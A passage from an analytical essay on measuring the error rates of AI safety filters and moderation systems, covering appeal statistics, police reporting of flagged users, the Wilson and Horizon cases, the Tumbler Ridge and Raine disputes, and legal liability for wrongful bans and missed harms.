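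### Why reversals don't measure error

Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and reversals. OpenAI's cover letter for 2025 gives no such totals and refers readers to separate data files. Anthropic's two latest half-years look like this:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bans | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Reversals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
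| Reversals per appeal | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals per ban | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Appeals became about three times as likely to succeed. The totals don't show whether this was because Anthropic wrongly banned more people, reviewed appeals more carefully, or received appeals from a different mix of users.

Maynard calls the reversal rate the nearest thing the Act provides to a "self-graded error rate". An invented company shows how far off that can be. It bans 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of the wrongly banned, 5% appeal, and reviewers reverse 60% of those bans. Of the others, 1% appeal, and reviewers mistakenly reverse 5%:

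| | Bans | Appeals | Reversals (on average) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrongful | 1,000 | 50 | 30 |
| Justified | 9,000 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 140 | 34.5 |

About 25% of appeals succeed, but the company reverses only 0.35% of its bans. In fact, 10% of the bans are wrong, and 970 people remain wrongly banned.

Now suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 bans were wrongful, but half of those people appealed, along with 90 of the other 9,900. The company would publish the same totals even though it had made a tenth as many errors. To tell the two cases apart, it has to review a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. In a sample of 300, it would expect to find about 30 wrongful bans in the first case and three in the second.

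In the first case, 36% of the people who appealed were wrongly banned, compared with 10% of everyone banned. Reviewers who know that 90% of all bans are correct should therefore be less than 90% confident that an appealed ban is correct.

Even figures that count errors can differ widely depending on what the company divides by. SmarterArticles quotes a Meta executive's estimate that one or two in ten of the company's removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and a later Meta figure that less than 0.1% of the content people produced in a quarter was wrongly removed. The second figure is a share of everything people posted, so it could be true even if a large share of removals were wrong.

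### Single refusals and approved users

Most refused questions don't need a proper appeal. If a filter wrongly refused 5,000 requests in 10 million, reviewing those refusals at ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours, and most users would have rephrased or looked elsewhere before anyone replied. A button for reporting mistakes is enough, provided that staff check a sample of the reports. A refusal does deserve a proper appeal if it counts toward a ban or is part of a pattern. A nurse who gets 50 refusals in a month has effectively lost the service, and one reviewer can deal with all 50 together.

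For people whose work constantly resembles prohibited use, it is better to decide in advance whether they should have access. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists, mentioned earlier, does this. OpenAI started a scheme for security researchers, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team.

When vetting reduces the share of requests that are prohibited, a smaller share of flags is correct. The hypothetical filter's flags were correct 27% of the time when 2% of requests were prohibited. If vetting cuts that 2% to 1 in 10,000 and the filter's error rates stay the same, only about 0.18% of flags are correct. That is below the 1% threshold for refusals in the earlier example, so the company should answer. But a trained virologist with bad intentions, or a thief using the virologist's account,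 could do more damage than an amateur. If a miss were ten times as harmful, the threshold would fall to 0.1% and refusal would be justified again. A company can therefore reasonably refuse requests on the most dangerous subjects, even from approved users.

The applicant should bear the burden of proof, because only they can prove who they are and what they work on, and they can do so before anything urgent depends on the answer. In return, the company should publish its criteria, decide within a set time, and give reasons for a rejection that the applicant can contest. Otherwise, the programme could shut out researchers without a well-known employer, whom it is meant to help, and approval would depend more on the prestige of an applicant's institution than on risk.

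## Reporting users to the police and using flags as evidence

A company can't undo a mistaken report to the police the way it can undo a mistaken ban. The police may search the user's home or read years of messages before they hear the user's side. Investigators and judges then rely on the filter's output much as they rely on a fingerprint match.

### What companies must report

American law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence.

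The law doesn't require providers to look for the material, partly because a company that scanned private files on government orders might count as the government's agent. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, would then apply to the scan, and prosecutors could lose the evidence.

Britain's reporting duty took effect on 7 April 2026. Ofcom's *Duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content* explains that the duty applies to services on which one user may encounter another's content. These services must report any abuse content they detect, including grooming, to the National Crime Agency, unless they already report it to a foreign body such as NCMEC. Overseas providers have to report only content with a link to the UK. Like the American law, the duty doesn't require anyone to search for abuse content. It may not cover a private conversation with a chatbot,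 since no other user sees the content.

The accompanying regulations require each report to include information such as upload times, IP addresses and account data. Providers must also give each report one of three priority levels, which sets the deadline, and keep the content and user data for a year. Digital Policy Alert's (2026) summary of the regulations lists nothing about how reliable the detection was.

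A provider that breaches the British duty risks a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Reporting false information is also an offence, but only if the person knows the information is false or is reckless about it, so a company risks little by making an honest mistake. Both countries therefore give companies a reason to report when in doubt.

US federal law imposes no comparable duty to report threats of violence. A provider may give the police a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure, and the provider decides what counts as an emergency.

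### Matching known images and classifying new ones

Abuse material reaches the police through two kinds of filter with very different error rates. The first compares an upload with a list of images already judged illegal. In the simplest version, software computes a short code, called a hash, from each file. Two different files almost never produce the same code by accident, but changing a single pixel prevents a match. Companies therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone crops or compresses a picture.

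The best-known perceptual hash is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. When the European Commission proposed a law on detecting abuse material in 2022, it cited an estimate that PhotoDNA is wrong at most once in 50 billion. The risk to a user depends on what the 50 billion refers to. If it refers to comparisons between pairs of images, a harmless photograph checked against a list of five million known images has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match.

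Apple published a clearer figure in 2021 for a system it later abandoned. It tested 100 million harmless images against NCMEC's list and got three false matches, which gives an upper limit of about 8 in 100 million for the false-match rate. That rate covers only accidental matches, and researchers soon deliberately made pairs of unrelated images that Apple's software treated as the same.

A technically correct match can also mislead the police, because someone may have put a legal picture on the list. A match also doesn't establish why a person had the image. Facebook studied 150 accounts it had reported to NCMEC in 2020 and early 2021, and estimated that more than 75% of the users had shown no malicious intent. Some had shared the material out of outrage.

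The second kind of filter, a classifier, judges pictures that nobody has seen before. Unlike a list of old images, it can find a child who is being abused now, but it makes far more mistakes. The Commission also cited a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection charity, that could be set to catch 80% of the abuse material in a test set with 99.9% of its flags correct. If half of that test set was abuse material, the false positive rate was about 0.08%. Where 1 image in 10,000 is abusive, only about 9% of the same filter's flags would be correct. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the flags they checked from OpenAI's new classifier, but that figure covers only high-confidence flags.

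Police figures on reports are rarer. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained some for 2020, when NCMEC sent Ireland 4,192 referrals. The police confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and counted 471 (11%) as false positives. More than two thirds of the referrals are in neither group, so the figures don't show how often reports are right. Even a small error rate would affect many people. If 1% of OpenAI's 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 were mistaken, that would be nearly 1,300 reports.

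### Whether a person looked at the file

In the United States, the police may need a warrant to open a reported file if nobody at the company has opened it. The leading case is *United States v. Wilson* (2021), from the federal appeals court that covers California.

Luke Wilson attached four images to an email in 2015, and Google's software matched them with images its staff had previously classified as abuse material. Google reported them to NCMEC with a code for the type of content. No one at Google or NCMEC opened Wilson's copies. NCMEC passed them to a police task force in San Diego, where an agent opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

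The prosecution relied on the private search doctrine. If a private person has already searched something and reports what they found, the police may repeat that search without a warrant, because they learn nothing new. The court held that the agent had gone further than Google because he learned what the four images showed, whereas Google had supplied only a label. It didn't matter that a Google employee had once looked at identical images, because those had come from someone else. The court threw out the evidence and Wilson's federal conviction.

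Other courts have ruled differently. A California appeals court had upheld Wilson's state conviction on the same evidence a year earlier, and two federal appeals courts had allowed similar searches in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020). They reasoned that a hash match made it virtually certain what the police would find.

That argument depends on the accuracy of matching, so it shouldn't extend to classifiers. An exact match means that a person has at least seen the same picture once, but a classifier may flag a picture that no one except the user has ever seen. The chance that the flagged picture is abuse material may be 72% or 9%.

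Under *Wilson*, the police can still use an unreviewed report to ask a judge for a warrant. But the suspect isn't there to object, so the judge needs to know whether the report rests on a match or a classifier, and how often reports like it are right. NCMEC's form lets a company state whether it viewed the entire file. If the company leaves that blank, the police may have to seek a warrant for a file that a reviewer has already seen, which can delay an urgent case.

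### The father who photographed his son

Human review does not always prevent a false report. Kashmir Hill described the best-known example in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, August 2022). In February 2021, a San Francisco father, whom she called Mark, noticed that his son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone automatically copied the photographs to Google's servers.

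Google's classifier flagged photographs Mark had taken, and two days after taking them he lost his account, including his email, photographs and phone number. Google also reported him. The San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in the account, including his location history and searches. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark to tell him, because his email address and phone number no longer worked.

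Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. They had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which they considered problematic. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it was a private family moment he might have filmed. He sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore his account.

The reviewers in Mark's case judged the same pictures as the classifier and didn't know about the nurse's request, so they weren't an independent second test. The police had more information, which made their finding the closest thing to a reference standard in the case, but Google ignored it.

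### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's failure to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker looks like the opposite mistake, although its filter had flagged the attacker's account. Eight people died in the shooting on 10 February 2026, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) put the number of injured at about 25. Just over two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had considered whether the flagged account broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI saw no "credible and imminent planning", which its standard for a referral required.

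The attacker then opened a second account. OpenAI had software meant to catch banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

British Columbia disputes part of this history. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, the leaders made the mistake, and testing the accuracy of the classifier or the reviewers would have missed it. A company therefore needs to record each reviewer's recommendation and, if it is overruled, who overruled it and why.

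OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria. A user no longer has to discuss a target, a method and a time before the company considers a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

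The statement about the June 2025 account is weaker evidence for the new criteria than it sounds, because everyone now knows what that user did. OpenAI could test the criteria better by removing the names from several hundred old cases, including the attacker's, and having new reviewers apply the criteria to all of them. It would then learn how many other people it would have reported.

O'Leary also dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so at least some of the changes probably came before the shooting. A company that loosens its criteria should apply the looser criteria to recently banned accounts as well as new ones. If OpenAI had done this in time, it might have found the account.

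Looser criteria for referring users to the police aren't always better. Suppose a company has banned 1,000 accounts for violent content, and two belong to people who will attack someone. Under strict criteria, the company refers 20 accounts, including one of the two. Under loose criteria, it refers 300, including both. The extra 280 referrals find one attacker, or about 0.36%. If failing to refer an attacker is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, a referral is worthwhile when the chance that the user is an attacker exceeds about 0.1%, so the extra referrals are worthwhile. But if the police could prevent only one in ten attacks after a referral, failing to refer an attacker would be only 100 times as bad. The threshold would then rise to about 1%, and the extra referrals would not be worthwhile.

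The same reasoning can justify referring a user to the police on weaker evidence than a ban would need, although OpenAI's old standard was stricter for referrals. A ban did little to stop someone who could open another account, while a call to the police might have saved lives. How much evidence a referral needs depends on how the police respond, since a quiet conversation harms an innocent person far less than an armed raid.

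Canada hasn't settled what companies must do. Bill C-34, introduced in 2026, would require a chatbot service to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, and direct them to a crisis service where a human is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* describes a duty to publish safety plans and statistics instead of a duty to report incidents. A new commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. In September Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, though The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) notes that he may have meant this bill.

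A crisis service would give companies a milder option than reporting users to the police, much as diversion gives them a milder option than refusing a request. The service could act on weak evidence because a novelist flagged by mistake would lose only a few minutes.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating OpenAI. The office asked the company in February for its policies and the attacker's interactions with its products, opened an investigation in June when it didn't comply, and in September ordered it to hand them over. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). The investigation concerns the use of personal information and whether ChatGPT's replies could influence behaviour, so it may not settle what the right standard for a referral was.

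### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales start by assuming that the computer worked. Previously, section 69 of a 1984 statute required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the result, as summarised in a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

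The Law Commission recommended repealing the rule in 1997, and a presumption of correct operation replaced it in 2000. A defendant can rebut this presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that once someone shows the software may not have been working, the side relying on it must prove that it was.

The Post Office used the legal presumption that computers operate correctly against the people who ran its branches. From 1999, it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft and fraud after its accounting system, Horizon, showed shortfalls (Bentham's Gaze, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*). To rebut the presumption, a defendant needed evidence of faults, but the Post Office and Horizon's maker, Fujitsu, held the records. In 2019, a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could have caused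 the shortfalls. In 2024, Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in a single act.

Reform of the presumption has been slow. The government took evidence from January to April 2025. In March 2026, several members of the House of Lords backed an amendment to abolish the presumption and have court rules provide a fair chance to challenge computer evidence. According to Parallel Parliament, one of them, Lord Beamish, thought the government had put the problem in the "too hard to deal with" category. He also complained that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, one of its earlier computer systems.

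The government turned to narrower changes in the rules of court. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had raised the issue (*Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, 2026). The draft would encourage lawyers to comply with existing conditions for hearsay from computers but leave the presumption unchanged. The next amendments, made in June as *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, didn't change the part on hearsay.

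The committee worried about "potentially severe consequences" if every case involving a computer required proof that the computer was working. That is a fair concern because many prosecutions include text messages. Courts could reasonably keep the presumption for software that only records or transmits something, such as the time of a message, and drop it for software that reaches a conclusion, as proposed Rule 707 is meant to do in the United States.

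Even full abolition would leave a gap for safety filters, because a filter can work properly and still be wrong. Horizon's false shortfalls, by contrast, came from faults. The invented filter from earlier flags 49 permitted items for every 18 prohibited ones, even though it has no fault. A prosecutor could prove that it was operating properly without showing whether its flag was correct. Probable Futures argued in a submission to the government that prosecutors should acknowledge the errors of such software as evidence that may help the defendant. For a filter, this would mean disclosing its error rate even if nobody had alleged a fault.

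### What a report should contain

In many abuse cases the jury sees the image itself, so the flag matters most at the start, when an officer decides whom to investigate and a judge decides whether to allow a search. The error rate therefore has to be in the original report. For a case like Mark's, it might read:

> Our classifier (version 3.4) flagged one photograph, which does not match any known image. One trained reviewer opened the whole file and judged that it shows abuse. Of the last 300 reports made this way with known outcomes, 12 were wrong, so the error rate is probably below 6.4%. The reviewer did not see any messages about the photograph and did not look for a medical reason. We have not confirmed who took it or who was using the account.

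The figure of 12 in 300 covers the classifier and the reviewer together, so it would make a report that nobody had checked look more reliable than it is. The classifier's error rate alone would make reviewed reports look less reliable than they are. If a report is based on a match with a known image, the company should also state whether the match was exact or perceptual and who classified the original image. The case outcomes used to calculate error rates must come from a representative sample, because police may be more likely to send back results from cases that led to a conviction.

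For threats of violence, the police need the sentence that triggered the flag, the surrounding conversation, and any sign that the user was writing fiction. The company should also state which facts it inferred, because "the user named a school" and "the user lives near the school" may come from very different sources.

Defence lawyers may use a stated error rate to attack a sound case, but the figure puts a judge in a better position to decide whether to approve a search, and a rate of 4% will often strengthen a warrant application. Careful reports take time, which matters when a child may be in danger, but software can fill in the filter's version and error rates automatically. A company can also send an urgent report at once, mark it as unreviewed and add the reviewer's findings later.

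The police should also tell the company how each case ended. If they find an innocent explanation, the company should treat the case like a successful appeal, unless it has other grounds for the ban. It should also count the report as a false positive, even if its own reviewer still disagrees.

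## Liability for wrongful blocks and for missed harm

People harmed by a filter's mistake can also sue for compensation. In the United States, someone who wrongly loses an account has little chance of winning, while families who say OpenAI missed a danger have filed dozens of suits. This difference matters for validation because it affects which mistake a company would rather make.

### Section 230(c)(2) and good faith

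Congress passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, partly so that websites could remove offensive material without becoming responsible for everything they missed. Paragraph (c)(2) protects a service from civil liability when it restricts, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". This protection depends on the company's own opinion of the material, so the company doesn't have to show that its filter was right or that anyone had tested it.

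The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022, alleging that Gmail sent its fundraising emails to spam for political reasons. In 2023 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, calling the question of bad faith a close one but finding that the committee hadn't alleged enough to show it. A company that runs a filter in good faith would presumably be protected from liability too, even if the filter had a terrible false positive rate.

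Plaintiffs do better when they can point to an improper motive. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230(c)(2) doesn't protect a security company that blocks a rival's program to hurt competition.

Companies often don't need Section 230(c)(2) to defend removing users' posts. Paragraph (c)(1) prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of what other people post, and many courts have applied it to removals too, without requiring good faith. It is less clear how either paragraph applies when a chatbot refuses to answer, since the missing text would have been the company's own.

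### Terms of service

A contract claim depends on terms that the company wrote, which usually reserve a broad right to suspend accounts and limit what a user can recover. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 if a court enforces the cap, even if the account was essential to a business.

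A specific promise can still bind a company. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let people who had lost money to fraudulent ads sue Meta for breaking a promise to act against such ads, because that duty came from the contract. By the same reasoning, a platform that promises a human review before every ban might have to provide one. This also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

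European courts are more willing to strike down the terms of service themselves. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that Facebook's terms were invalid because they didn't require the company to notify users before suspending them and to hear their side. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić, whose account X had restricted after he posted about a proposed European law on child abuse material. The court held that X couldn't rely on a term that let it limit its service at any time and for any reason.

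Some American plaintiffs have received settlements without winning in court. In 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $25 million, X about $10 million and YouTube about $24.5 million to settle Donald Trump's suits over his 2021 suspensions. A judge had already dismissed the suit against X (then Twitter). Trump was president when the companies settled, so the sums don't indicate what other plaintiffs could expect.

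### Defamation, discrimination and data protection

Defamation requires a false statement to a third person, so a ban notice sent only to the user doesn't qualify, but an alert to parents or another platform might. In a later round of the Malwarebytes dispute, the Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that calling a program "malicious" and a "threat" could be a false statement of fact under advertising law. A court might say the same of a message that calls a named user a child abuser. Federal law separately bars most suits over reports to NCMEC unless the provider committed intentional misconduct or acted with malice or certain kinds of recklessness.

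In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled against a radio host named Walters in an early defamation case about AI. ChatGPT had generated a false accusation that he embezzled money. Walters lost partly because the journalist who received the accusation didn't believe it and partly because Walters proved no damage. The judge also held that knowing software can make mistakes is different from knowing that a particular statement is probably false. A company that sends a flag to the police would find it harder to argue that nobody believed the flag.

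Courts have also rejected discrimination claims under Section 230. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a civil rights claim by Sikhs for Justice, a group whose page Facebook had blocked in India. Claims about software that screens job applicants are doing better. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant alleges that a screening tool turned him down for more than 100 jobs. A federal court in California accepted that Workday, which only supplies the tool, could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. If similar claims ever extend to account bans, a filter's error rates for each group will be central evidence.

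In Europe, data protection law gives a banned user another way to seek redress. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The GDPR also allows compensation for distress if the person proves it.

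### How a flag becomes evidence of knowledge

Someone who sues over missed harm usually alleges negligence. They must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, and that this caused the harm. A flag from the filter is most useful for showing a lack of reasonable care, because it suggests that the company could have foreseen the danger. It doesn't create a duty or prove that acting on the flag would have changed the outcome.

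How much a flag proves about what the company knew depends on who saw it. If nobody did, it shows only that the software detected something. Once a reviewer has read the conversation, an employee knows what it contained. A report from a victim may add facts that no filter detected.

In *Doe v. X Corp.* (August 2025), the Ninth Circuit let two boys sue Twitter over its alleged delay in reporting a sexual video of them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The boys said Twitter left the video up for days after one of them had reported it and sent proof of his age. Section 230 blocked most of their claims, but not this one, because the duty to report begins when a provider knows about the material and doesn't depend on its role as a publisher. An unconfirmed software flag may not count as that kind of knowledge.

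### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* relies on the company's own moderation scores, alleging that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but OpenAI never ended a conversation.

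These scores aren't necessarily true probabilities, and more than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less. If OpenAI's software recorded the scores during the conversations, the company had warnings and did nothing with them. If someone calculated the scores afterwards with the same software, they show only that OpenAI could have detected the danger.

The steep rise in one teenager's flags would have justified review by a trained person, even if many of the flags were wrong. OpenAI couldn't have treated every flag as an emergency. It estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But refusing to discuss suicide methods would have required much less evidence than calling the police.

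The filter also gave Adam's last photograph, which showed the means of his suicide, a score of 0% for self-harm, although he had been discussing suicide for months. A filter that scores each image separately can't use that history, so a test on separate images wouldn't reveal the problem.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also blames his misuse of the platform. The referrals may help both sides, since OpenAI can cite them as evidence that a safeguard worked, and the parents can argue that the software responded to the danger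 more than 100 times but still continued the conversation.

San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman is now handling the case together with similar ones. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen such suits in July 2026 and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. In August, Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The families were still waiting for an answer on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

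The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is suing OpenAI in federal court over his suicide. A related state case concerns his mother's death. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

### Suits over users who threatened other people

According to the complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), OpenAI's software flagged a man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" on 28 August 2025 and closed his account. He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day "after carefully reviewing" the account. The next day it apologised for closing the account by mistake and restored it.

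In November, a man's former girlfriend told OpenAI that he was using ChatGPT to stalk her. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, never followed up. Police arrested him in January, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and with communicating bomb threats.

Her claims include negligent entrustment, which usually applies to someone who lends a car to a driver they know to be dangerous. Her own report is stronger evidence for this claim than the flag. The complaint argues that his arrest proved the flag correct, but a bomb threat doesn't show what he had typed five months earlier. It also criticises the reviewer for restoring an account with conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Those titles come from a screenshot he sent her in late September, about four weeks after the review, so the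 reviewer may not have been able to see them. His chat logs, which she doesn't have, could settle the point.

In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Suits like this could discourage companies from reversing bans, because if a user wins an appeal and later hurts someone, the victim's lawyers can quote the company's apology.

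Other suits allege that OpenAI should have warned the police. Michigan Public (2026) reported the first seven from Tumbler Ridge in April, and by September there were dozens. The later suits blame executives responsible for the company's public image for the alleged refusal to call the police. OpenAI disputes this (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). A dismissal on that ground wouldn't decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

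In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who learns that a patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Unlike a therapist, a chatbot company serves many people at once and isn't trained to judge threats, but it may have a far more complete record of what the user said.

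### What the FTC requires of accuracy claims

State governments are suing OpenAI over what it told the public. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued first, in June 2026, accusing the company under the state's deceptive practices law of misrepresenting ChatGPT. Eight more states followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without good grounds, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also point out that some of its guardrails are easy to get around.

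The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a similar national law, has already settled three cases about detection software. None concerned a chatbot, but the orders come close to setting validation standards:

| Company | Accuracy at issue | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid, pharmacies (2023) | Thousands of false face matches, and no measured error rate | No face recognition for security for five years, and tests before using other automated biometric security systems |
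| Evolv, weapons scanners (2024) | A missed seven-inch knife, then false alarms of about 50% | No misleading claims about detection, false alarms or tests, and a way out of their contracts for some schools |
| Workado, AI-text detector (2025) | 98% advertised, 53% in a test on general text | Reliable evidence for any accuracy claim, kept on file, and a notice to customers |

Rite Aid used face recognition to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC, the system matched one suspect more than 900 times in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Nobody could have visited all those stores in that time, so checking the company's own alerts would have exposed the fault. Staff acting on false matches followed customers, accused them in front of their families and searched an 11-year-old girl. One supplier's contract disclaimed any promise of accuracy, but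 the FTC still held Rite Aid responsible for not testing the system.

The Rite Aid order requires tests under conditions close to real use, with results broken down by characteristics such as race and sex, before a system goes live and regularly afterwards. If Rite Aid can't control the risks, it has to stop using the system. A company that bans people could adopt these requirements almost unchanged.

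Evolv's case shows the usual trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms. A student at a New York school was stabbed with a knife that Evolv's scanner had missed. The school then made the scanner more sensitive, and about half of its alarms were then false. The order bars Evolv from misleading customers about either kind of error but doesn't require it to run any tests.

Workado's detector was only slightly better than a coin toss on general writing. Its developers had trained it mainly on academic text, but the company advertised it for much broader use. Such a detector could be accurate on academic abstracts and still be useless on blog posts.

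These orders bind only the companies that agreed to them, and Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025. The FTC can also cancel an order, as it did in December 2025 with a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service. Evolv and Workado can also comply with their orders by publishing no accuracy figures. Only Rite Aid's order makes testing a condition of using the system.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

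The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification can make an old product count as new.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Safety filters closely fit the description of products meant to prevent damage, and for such products a court must also consider any failure to prevent it. A firm that supplies a filter as a component can be liable alongside the company that built the chatbot, and terms of service can't exclude this liability.

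The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in two ways. Someone who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. And the court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company doesn't disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
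- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

A court can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and its validation records may be its best evidence. In a case like Raine's, the family could ask for the scores, the thresholds and the tests on long conversations, and a company that had kept none of them would be in a weak position.

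The directive does much less for people whom a filter wrongly blocks. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the person doesn't use for work. It leaves out:

- lost income and other purely financial loss
- damage to reputation
- discrimination
- breaches of privacy
- data and property used only for work.

A teacher who loses the accounts that bring in her students would get nothing for her lost earnings. A father whose family photographs disappear with his account might have a claim if the company destroyed them, but probably not if it only locked him out. Someone who develops a diagnosed illness after a false accusation might also have a claim, if the accusation counts as a safety defect. National law may still compensate some of the other losses. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make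 claims over AI easier to prove, including some about discrimination, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

### Should validation earn legal protection?

In both America and Europe, missing a danger can cost a company far more than banning an innocent user. If a wrongful ban costs the company at most $240 and a missed killing costs it $10 million, then under the threshold formula the company should ban anyone with more than about a 0.0024% chance of killing someone, or 1 in 42,000. The earlier example, which also counted the harm to users, required 90% certainty for an ordinary ban. Bad publicity and lost customers from wrongful bans would raise the company's threshold, but probably not to 90%.

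One proposed remedy would reduce the damages a company faces, or require the plaintiff to prove more, if the company could show good test results for its filter. The company could then leave doubtful accounts open without risking ruin each time. Some American states already have laws of this type. In Ohio, a company that follows a recognised cybersecurity standard has a defence to certain claims after a data breach. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to companies that discover their own violations through testing, including red-teaming, and to those that follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

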